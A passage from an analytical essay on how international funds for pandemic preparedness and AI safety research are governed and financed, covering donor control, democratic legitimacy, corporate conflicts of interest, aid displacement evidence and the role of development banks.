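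Donors who cannot get extra votes may seek control by earmarking their contributions. Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, found that climate funds attached to development banks use weighted voting, while at UN climate funds, where countries expect equal votes, wealthy states pushed for the right to earmark. A board with equal votes can have little to decide if donors have earmarked most of the money.

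### The democratic objection

These boards spend public money on behalf of people who did not elect them. Critics of a fund with protected income can put the objection like this:

1. Officials who spend public money should answer to the voters who supplied it.
2. Voters enforce this mainly by electing a new government, which can change or stop the spending.
3. A fund with protected income prevents a new government from doing so.
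4. Such a fund therefore lacks the authority to spend public money.

Several electorates supply the money, which complicates the first premise. The Pandemic Fund reports that recipient countries contributed $4 billion alongside its $1.4 billion in grants. Some of that $4 billion was probably in their budgets already, but their voters still have a claim to be heard, which supports giving their governments seats. No world electorate exists to settle the matter, and Club de Madrid observes that global institutions have only "degrees of democratic legitimacy".

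The third premise is false for a fund that depends on replenishments, since France and the United States both cut their contributions to the Global Fund in a single round. It is much closer to true for a fund financed by an endowment or a treaty levy. This is awkward for advocates of separate funds, because the objection is to the very protection they want.

Legislatures consent to a fund at the start, by approving a treaty, a levy or a long-term pledge. That consent is real, and governments also bind their successors whenever they borrow, but it weakens over time. A voter who turns 18 in the last year of a 20-year pledge was not born when ministers signed it. Approving a purpose as broad as "pandemic preparedness" is also only weak consent to the projects a board may choose fifteen years later.

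Central banks are a precedent for shielding decisions from elections. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England sets the interest rate, and Parliament can take back the power to set rates. The comparison works for a fund with a narrow job and results that people can check. Anyone can compare inflation with a 2 percent target each month, whereas a preparedness fund's mistakes may come to light only in the next pandemic. A preparedness fund may also have to choose which countries get laboratories, a kind of decision the Bank of England doesn't make. Voters usually expect politicians to defend decisions about who receives public money more than any others.

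A sunset clause, which ends a fund's authority on a set date unless somebody renews it, would restore some control. Under the Pandemic Fund's clause, its board cannot approve grants after 8 September 2030. But the board can extend that date if the World Bank agrees, without a vote in any parliament. Donor governments could still withhold the new pledges the fund needs. An endowed fund with the same clause could extend its date without new pledges.

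Outside evaluation has a similar gap. The Pandemic Fund's secretariat commissions the fund's evaluations on the board's instructions. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group wanted the Bank's management to report regularly on the results of financial intermediary funds, but management refused because it considered this the job of each fund's own governing body. Even an excellent evaluation may change nothing if nobody outside the fund has the power to act on it.

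The objection does not seem strong enough to rule out protected income, but it is a good reason to protect only the amount of money and not the plan for spending it. Legislatures could commit the money for ten years and keep the right to change the fund's priorities halfway through, for example from laboratories to vaccine research. A new government could then correct a bad strategy without taking the money back. If thirty countries contributed, each parliament would have only a small say in the new priorities, so voters would control the fund less closely than they control a national budget.

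### People who cannot vote, complain or sue

All of these replies concern living voters, but many of the people a long-term fund should help are not yet born. They can't reward a board that protects them or complain about one that neglects them. In Weiss's planetary trust, the present generation is both trustee and beneficiary. A court would closely watch a trustee who stands to gain by spending the money on herself, but beneficiaries who are not yet born cannot ask a court to do so.

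Some of the people affected are alive but too young to vote. Club de Madrid points out that children will live longest with the results of today's spending and have the least say in it. Adults can go to court for them, and in 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court even let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. The children relied on a right in their national constitution, and no international fund provides an equivalent.

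Charity law has dealt with a related problem for centuries. A nephew who is left money in trust can sue a dishonest trustee, but when money is left "for the relief of the poor", no particular poor person owns a share, so in general none can sue. In England the Attorney General therefore enforces charitable purposes for the public, and the Charity Commission does most of the daily supervision. American states assign enforcement to their own attorneys general.

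A public official who enforces a trust's terms can have political interests too. In 2002 the trust behind the Milton Hershey School, which educates children from poor families in Pennsylvania, tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, won an injunction, and the sale collapsed. Selling would have spread the trust's money across many investments, which was probably safer for future pupils. But the proposed sale alarmed local workers, who could vote in that year's election for governor, in which Fisher was a candidate.

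The Global Fund already has an enforcer of this kind. It is legally a Swiss foundation, so a federal supervisory authority must approve any change to its bylaws or decision to close it, and receives its audited accounts. If it closed, its remaining assets would go back to the donors for similar purposes. This supervision protects the fund's stated purpose, but foundation supervisors do not normally question a lawful choice between treatment now and prevention later. One country's civil servants might also hesitate to confront a board that includes the world's largest donors.

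A fund that wanted somebody to speak for future people would probably have to create the post itself. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them, so complainants must be alive and know about the project.

National experience with such posts is discouraging. Israel's parliament gave a commissioner for future generations the power to demand information and delay bills, then let the post lapse after one five-year term. Hungary's commissioner could intervene in court cases until a new government merged the office into a general ombudsman's and reduced its powers. Wales has kept its commissioner since 2016. That commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot stop a decision. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that politicians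 more readily tolerate a commissioner who cannot obstruct them.

A fund's founders could protect a guardian more firmly by writing the post into every contribution agreement, along with the guardian's right to a fixed share of the fund's income, to see the fund's papers and to take the board to arbitration. Neither the board nor the largest donor should choose the guardian, but a panel of judges from several countries might.

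The guardian would also need a clear rule to enforce. An accountant could check a requirement that at least half of each year's grants go to work done before an emergency, whereas a duty of "fairness to future generations" would give arbitrators little basis for a ruling. The requirement would prevent the most likely abuse, which is spending everything on the current crisis, although a board could still meet it with badly chosen projects.

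### Companies that pay

Companies can influence a fund without giving it much money. In January 2018 the Global Fund announced a partnership with the brewer Heineken, whose experience of delivering beer across Africa was supposed to help medicines reach remote clinics. Health organisations objected because heavy drinking raises the risk of both HIV and tuberculosis. The fund suspended the partnership about two months later, after reports that Heineken's use of women to promote its beer in Africa had exposed them to sexual exploitation. Heineken had mainly offered advice, and in return it could present itself as a partner in public health while governments were considering limits on alcohol advertising.

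Some organisations avoid such disputes by refusing to work with whole industries. Under rules that governments adopted in 2016, WHO does not work with tobacco companies or arms makers, and must take particular care with other companies whose business harms health. This approach suits a health fund, which can manage without money from alcohol companies. But an AI safety fund that refused every company whose products create the risk would turn away the contributors with the most money and the clearest responsibility to pay.

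A seat on the board gives a company more direct influence. The Global Fund's one private-sector member sits on the donor side. That member and the private foundation can block a decision if only two donor governments join them. The fund is also a huge buyer of medicines, so a drug company has a commercial interest in who runs it. During the 2017 search for an executive director, critics argued that one candidate had a conflict of interest because he had recently led Cipla, a drug maker that counted the Global Fund as a major customer, according to Aidspan's *What Went Wrong with the Selection Process for a New Executive Director?*. An executive of Novartis, which makes malaria drugs, was among the five finalists for the post in 2026. The Pandemic Fund avoids part of this problem by reserving its non-government donor seat for non-profit organisations.

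A company without a board seat can still influence a fund's spending by earmarking its gift. Suppose a fund would have spent $20 million of its budget on making AI systems more reliable. If a company gives $15 million earmarked for that work, the board can move $15 million of the fund's other money elsewhere, and the earmark has no effect. If the company gives $30 million, the fund has to spend at least $10 million more on reliability than it had planned. The company gets research that may improve its products, and none of its gift pays for tests that might embarrass it.

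The hardest case is research that evaluates its own funders. In June 2018 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Five alcohol companies, including Heineken, had promised about two-thirds of the money, to be paid through a separate foundation that should have kept them at a distance from the trial. An inquiry found that officials had approached the industry for money and discussed the trial with it in advance. Reviewers also worried that the trial was more likely to detect a benefit to the heart than an increase in cancer. Paying through a foundation gives little protection if scientists and donors have already discussed the study.

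The AI Safety Fund supports tests of the kind of models its contributors sell, and those companies' industry body has run the fund since 2025. Nobody has shown that this arrangement has distorted its grants, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant might soften a damaging result without being asked. The independent panels in the UN's design for an AI fund are a useful safeguard, although donors would sit on the steering committee above them.

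The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied the harm from vehicle exhaust since 1980, may be a better model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding. An independent board oversees the institute, which publishes its results whether or not they suit the sponsors. Industry groups had questioned two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute's reanalysis, released in 2000, largely confirmed the findings, which strengthened the case for tighter pollution limits.

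An AI fund could copy most of this. Companies could pay by a fixed formula, with no earmarks and no vote on grants, and governments could provide enough of the budget for the fund to survive if a company left. Independent access to the product would be harder to reproduce. A scientist who studies exhaust can buy a car and measure its emissions without the manufacturer's permission, but a researcher who wants to test an AI model before its release needs access from the developer, who can withdraw it after an unwelcome result. Companies would therefore have to promise access in the same contract as the money, for a fixed period and with no right to stop publication.

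## Whether a separate fund adds money and results

A fund with a fair board and no conflicts of interest can still achieve little if it pays for work others would have paid for anyway. Its additionality is the difference between what happens with the fund and what would have happened without it.

Extra money and extra results need separate tests. Suppose a health ministry plans to spend $3 million on a laboratory, receives a $5 million grant for it and moves $2 million of its own money to roads. Spending on the laboratory rises from $3 million to $6 million, so the grant adds $3 million. If the ministry spends that $3 million on a grander building and tests no more samples than it would have otherwise, the grant adds no results. A fund can also improve results without adding money, for example by getting neighbouring countries to share their data.

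### Seven dollars for every dollar

The Pandemic Fund reports that its $1.4 billion in grants "unlocked" commitments of another $10.1 billion. Recipient countries promised $4.0 billion of this from their own budgets, and international lenders and donors promised $6.1 billion. The fund calculates this as more than $7 for every $1 it granted. "Unlocked" is accurate only for money that would not have gone to the same work without the grants.

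| Share that others would have spent anyway | Extra money from others | Extra money per dollar of grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.1 billion | $7.21 |
| 50% | $5.05 billion | $3.61 |
| 80% | $2.02 billion | $1.44 |
| 95% | $0.5 billion | $0.36 |

If the share is 80 percent, the true gain is about $2 billion. That would still be a good result, since each dollar of grants would bring in more than one additional dollar. But the fund has not published an estimate of the share, and without one the ratio is weak evidence of the fund's effect.

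There are reasons to think the share is high. Most governments already spend something on surveillance, and an applicant that wants to look committed has an incentive to count it. According to Devex's *A new model for funding global health takes shape*, about $4 of every $7 came from multilateral development banks. These banks often take a year or more to prepare a loan, so some of the projects were probably under way before the fund made its grant. If a bank is already preparing a $70 million health loan and the fund adds $10 million, the fund can report leverage of seven to one, even though the bank could equally claim that its loan attracted the grant.

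A loan can also increase funding for preparedness without increasing the total funding a country receives. The World Bank gives each of the poorest countries a limited allocation, so a larger laboratory project may leave less for schools.

Some of the effect is probably real. A finance minister who would have borrowed for a road may choose laboratories instead if a grant covers part of the cost. Evaluators have not established how often this happens. The Pandemic Fund commissioned its *Stocktaking Review* (2023) from Boston Consulting Group, which drew on interviews and focus groups with more than 150 people. They widely praised the fund's quick start. The review left open how the fund could ensure its additionality and attract more outside money. The fund had completed only one round of grants, so it was too early to measure either. Global Solutions Initiative's *Multilateral interventions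 to achieve collective efficiency of Pandemic Fund governance* also reports doubts about the fund's ability to bring in co-financing.

### Whether health aid replaces a government's own spending

A grant may lead the recipient to spend less of its own money. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) examined 111 countries between 1995 and 2006. They estimated that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. The net effect of a dollar of aid on health spending therefore ranged from a 57-cent increase to a 14-cent decrease. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with governments spending more of their own money on health.

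Over a third of the WHO spending figures were missing, including 44 percent of those for low-income countries, so Lu and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also had to calculate each government's own spending by subtracting aid from the total, so overestimating aid would make the government's contribution look too small. They chose a method meant to reduce this bias.

The economist David Roodman reanalysed the data and explained his doubts in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that aid and domestic spending might move in opposite directions, but thought the study had not shown why. Donors may give more to countries whose governments spend little on health, which would produce the same pattern without any displacement. The study used earlier values of the data to separate cause from effect,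 but when Roodman used fewer of them, they began to fail the test of whether they were valid for this purpose.

Another critique, by Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid of Stanford, contained statistical errors, and they retracted it. In a later essay, *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), they argue that the effect varies. As aid rose, domestic health spending fell in some countries but stayed the same or increased in others. They suggest that governments may be less likely to withdraw money when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something governments already fund.

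Members of the original team stood by their finding in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013). They put the displacement at 46 cents per dollar, with a likely range of 24 to 67 cents, and pointed out that nobody knew whether governments would replace the money if aid fell.

A newer study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and finds an effect that looks much smaller. When health aid through the government rose by 1 percent relative to the economy, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 percent the next year. Federspiel and Borghi found no such fall for aid that bypassed the government, and the effect disappeared when they measured spending per person.

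The percentages make the effect look smaller than it may be, because governments on average spent about six times as much on health as they received in this kind of aid. At the sample's averages, the 0.026 percent reduction is roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid. In the model, about 69 percent of a year's change carries over into the next year, so if the extra aid continued, the reduction would build up to around 50 cents, close to the older estimate. This conversion is rough because countries differ enormously in how much aid they receive, but the two studies still disagree less than their headline numbers make it seem.

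Displacement is not always bad. A government may know better than a donor whether its people need clean water more than another clinic, and *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* questions whether the problem needs solving. That argument is weaker for global public goods. If a government moves money from disease surveillance to schools, its citizens may be better off, but other countries lose protection that their grant was supposed to buy.

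New grants can displace little domestic spending on preparedness in the poorest countries. Domestic sources in low-income countries provided only about 77 cents per person in 2022, so a new grant of $2 per person could displace at most 77 cents. The risk of displacement is greater in middle-income countries, where governments have more of their own money to withdraw.

### Cheap and expensive vaccines

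The income limit for Gavi support gave researchers a better way to measure the effect of that support. *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just below the limit, which could receive subsidised vaccines, with similar countries just above it, which could not. Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for roughly 75 percent of infants, but vaccination rates rose by less than ten percentage points, so most of those infants would apparently have received the vaccine anyway.

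Gavi's support had more effect on vaccines that countries were not already buying. The Center for Global Development reports that it increased vaccination against rotavirus, at $5 a dose, and probably against Hib, a cause of meningitis. Many countries just above the limit had not introduced the Hib vaccine themselves.

This evidence comes from countries near the income limit, which were the most able to pay, so gains may well have been larger in poorer countries. The result supports having a preparedness fund pay only for work that a health ministry has little reason to fund itself, such as connecting a laboratory to an international warning network.

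### Whether new funds take donors from old ones

A donor can also pay for a new fund by cutting its other giving. If a government gives $100 million to a new pandemic fund and cuts $100 million from malaria treatment, the new fund grows but total funding does not. The Center for Global Development's *World Leaders* (2021) argues for a new fund and acknowledges this danger, but says that diversion "must not – and need not – happen". This is a hope about political will, and the article offers no data to support it.

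The little evidence available does not show that new funds divert large sums from existing ones. In 2022, the year the Pandemic Fund opened, the Global Fund raised about $1.6 billion more than in its previous round. It might have raised even more without a new competitor, but the two funds could evidently grow at the same time. The 2025 cuts look like part of the wider fall in aid, since the Pandemic Fund had also missed its target. Diversion is a greater risk now, because a ministry with a shrinking aid budget has to take any new contribution from something else.

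More funds also mean more paperwork. In its first round the Pandemic Fund received 179 full applications and chose 19. If each of the 160 unsuccessful applications had cost a hypothetical $50,000 in staff time, the total would be $8 million, a little over 2 percent of the $338 million awarded. That is tolerable for one fund but harder to justify when a small health ministry has to apply separately to half a dozen, each with its own forms and reporting rules. *The Pandemic Fund*, an online assessment of the original proposal, lists "further fragmentation" among its weaknesses.

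### The case for national budgets and development banks

Critics of separate funds can point first to the money countries already spend on pandemic preparedness and response, an estimated $230 billion in 2022 according to the Center for Global Development's *Financing for Future Pandemics*. The Pandemic Fund's grants, at less than $500 million a year, equal about 0.2 percent of that. If finance ministries raised their own spending by 1 percent, they would add more than four times as much as the fund awards in a year. A national programme can also keep paying its staff after a three-year grant ends, and voters know who is responsible if it fails.

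Development banks can provide more money than donors give them. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) serves 78 of the world's poorest countries. Donors gave $23.7 billion to its current three-year round, which became a $100 billion package (Strohecker, 2026, *World Bank aims to match record $100 billion funding round*). Spending 3 percent of such a package on preparedness would provide $1 billion a year, more than twice what the Pandemic Fund awards. The banks also have staff, procurement rules and long relationships with finance ministries, so nobody has to build a new institution.

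Bank lending for health is already growing. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, cites preliminary figures showing that health finance from regional development banks rose by 32 percent, or $270 million, in 2026. That rise followed a 48 percent drop the year before. The World Bank's health finance rose by 2 percent, or $91 million. Peter Piot, who helped establish the Global Fund, expects the banks to become the main outside source of health funding. For now, the increases are far too small to make up for the fall in grants, which was 12 percent in 2025 and another 5 percent in 2026.

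Sassmannshausen reports that low-income countries raised their own health spending by an average of 8 percent a year between 2024 and 2026. This suggests that governments replace at least some aid when it disappears, which bears on the question Murray and colleagues left open. It is also the best recent evidence for relying on national budgets, although an 8 percent rise from a very low base buys little.

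### What the $100 billion includes

The figure of $100 billion has been linked to two IDA rounds. Donors agreed on the current round in December 2024, and it runs until June 2028. In December 2026 donors and the World Bank met in Tashkent to launch the next round, which covers July 2028 to June 2031. They have not raised $100 billion for it. Anna Bjerde, the Bank's managing director of operations, told Reuters that it "would be great to get to $100 billion".

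The package is also much larger than the aid behind it. Less than a quarter of the current round comes from new donor contributions, and most of the rest comes from repayments of old loans and borrowing on financial markets. The Center for Global Development's *A Big IDA22 Risks Shortchanging Future Replenishments* explains that donors gave less in grants for this round than for one four rounds earlier, yet the total was about twice as large, mainly because IDA had started to issue debt. Interest rates have since made that debt expensive, so future rounds may be considerably smaller. IDA's leverage is more solid than the Pandemic Fund's because the Bank actually borrows the money, but part of that money is an advance on later rounds.

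Countries must also repay what they borrow from the banks. Campaigners quoted by Sassmannshausen warn that borrowers could end up replacing vanishing grants with debt on terms the public often can't see. Federspiel and Borghi's results suggest the average effect on health budgets is small. If a country's external debt payments doubled relative to its economy, the government's share of health spending would fall by about half a percentage point the next year, and patients' share would rise by a similar amount. A few countries could still face a severe crisis even if the average effect is small, but IDA partly allows for this by giving grants to countries in or near debt distress. More than half of its recipients get at least some of their money as grants.

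Another way to help the poorest countries is to move better-off borrowers out of IDA, which would leave more of its cheap money for the rest. Martínez (2026) argues in *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* that the World Bank's main lending arm is too cautious and could safely lend to more of the countries that now use IDA.

### Loans for national benefits, grants for global ones

The main problem with loans is that the borrower pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a surveillance network costs $50 million and is worth $35 million to the country that builds it and $40 million to everyone else. The world would gain $25 million, but the country would lose $15 million if it borrowed the full cost at market rates, so a sensible finance minister would refuse the loan.

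Countries' use of the International Monetary Fund's resilience loans fits this reasoning. The loans are cheap, and their two official purposes are pandemic preparedness and climate change. Yet the Center for Global Development found in 2025 that of the 26 countries using them, only Jordan had sought money for preparedness. It attributes this partly to strict eligibility rules and partly to governments seeing the next pandemic as a distant risk. The rules may keep other countries out, but all 26 had already met them, so the choice of purpose was largely their own.

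A development bank can solve the problem by making the loan cheaper. Since 2024 the World Bank has offered middle-income countries incentives to borrow for projects with cross-border benefits, including preparedness. Depending on the project, a country may be able to borrow more, take longer to repay or receive a grant that lowers the interest. For the $50 million network, cutting the rate on a 20-year loan from 5 percent to 1 percent would save the country about $15.5 million in today's money, enough to make the project worthwhile.

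Either donors or the Bank, out of its own surplus, must pay for that discount. The free-rider problem therefore returns, but over $15 million instead of $50 million, which is an advantage over a fund that would cover the full cost. This also suggests that the choice between funds and banks is less stark than critics claim, since a fund could supply the $15 million and a bank could lend the other $35 million. The Center for Global Development recommends this kind of blending. If the fund's grants persuaded countries to take such loans, its leverage claim would be largely true.

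For some public goods, no single country has a good reason to borrow. A country that borrowed to develop a universal influenza vaccine would owe the whole debt, while every country could use the knowledge. The same is true of AI safety research. Development banks are also poorly placed to fund that research, because they lend mainly to developing countries and most of the researchers work in richer ones. The realistic alternative to a global AI fund is for national research agencies to pay for the work and coordinate their grants.

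| Work | Most suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, clinics and national stockpiles | National budgets, with loans for buildings and equipment | Most of the benefit stays in the country |
| Surveillance in middle-income countries | A loan combined with a grant | The country gains a good deal, but less than the full cost |
| Surveillance in the poorest countries | Grants from a fund or from IDA | Governments have little money to contribute and may already be in debt |
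| International health standards | WHO dues | A body with the authority to set them already exists |
| Vaccine research for worldwide use | Pooled grants | Nobody can borrow against a benefit that goes to everyone |
| AI safety research | Coordinated national grants or a pooled fund | The results are open to all, and few of the researchers are in countries that borrow from development banks |

Most of these routes use existing institutions, which supports the critics. Whether a separate fund should provide the grants depends on how easily those institutions could change. The panel that proposed the Pandemic Fund's predecessor in 2021 concluded that adapting them would take longer than building something new. Governments have since paid to set up the fund, so closing it now would save only its running costs.

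### A study that could settle it

Roodman thought the best way to measure displacement would be to give health aid to countries at random, but doubted that any donor would agree. The Pandemic Fund could randomize more easily because it receives far more applications than it can fund. It could hold a lottery among proposals that its reviewers rated equally. If the board disliked that, researchers could compare countries that scored just above the cut-off with those just below, much as Dykstra and colleagues did with Gavi's income limit.

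To test whether a fund adds money, evaluators would need each country's preparedness spending from every source and its other health spending, to see whether one had grown at the other's expense. They would also need to check whether development banks lent less to the countries that won grants. To test whether the fund improves results, they could compare how quickly countries with and without grants detected and reported outbreaks over at least five years, using surprise exercises in countries that had no outbreaks.

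A similar comparison is needed for donors, between the total health aid of governments that joined the fund and those that did not, before and after it opened. Governments that joined may already have been more generous, so comparing changes in aid would be more informative than comparing levels.

With only 67 projects so far, such a study could miss a small effect, and countries that lose in one round may win in the next. The leverage claim would be easier to check. Before the board decides on a proposal, each lender and ministry could state in writing what it will spend if the grant is refused. Some would understate the figure to make the grant look decisive, but researchers could compare the statements with what happened to the proposals the board turned down.
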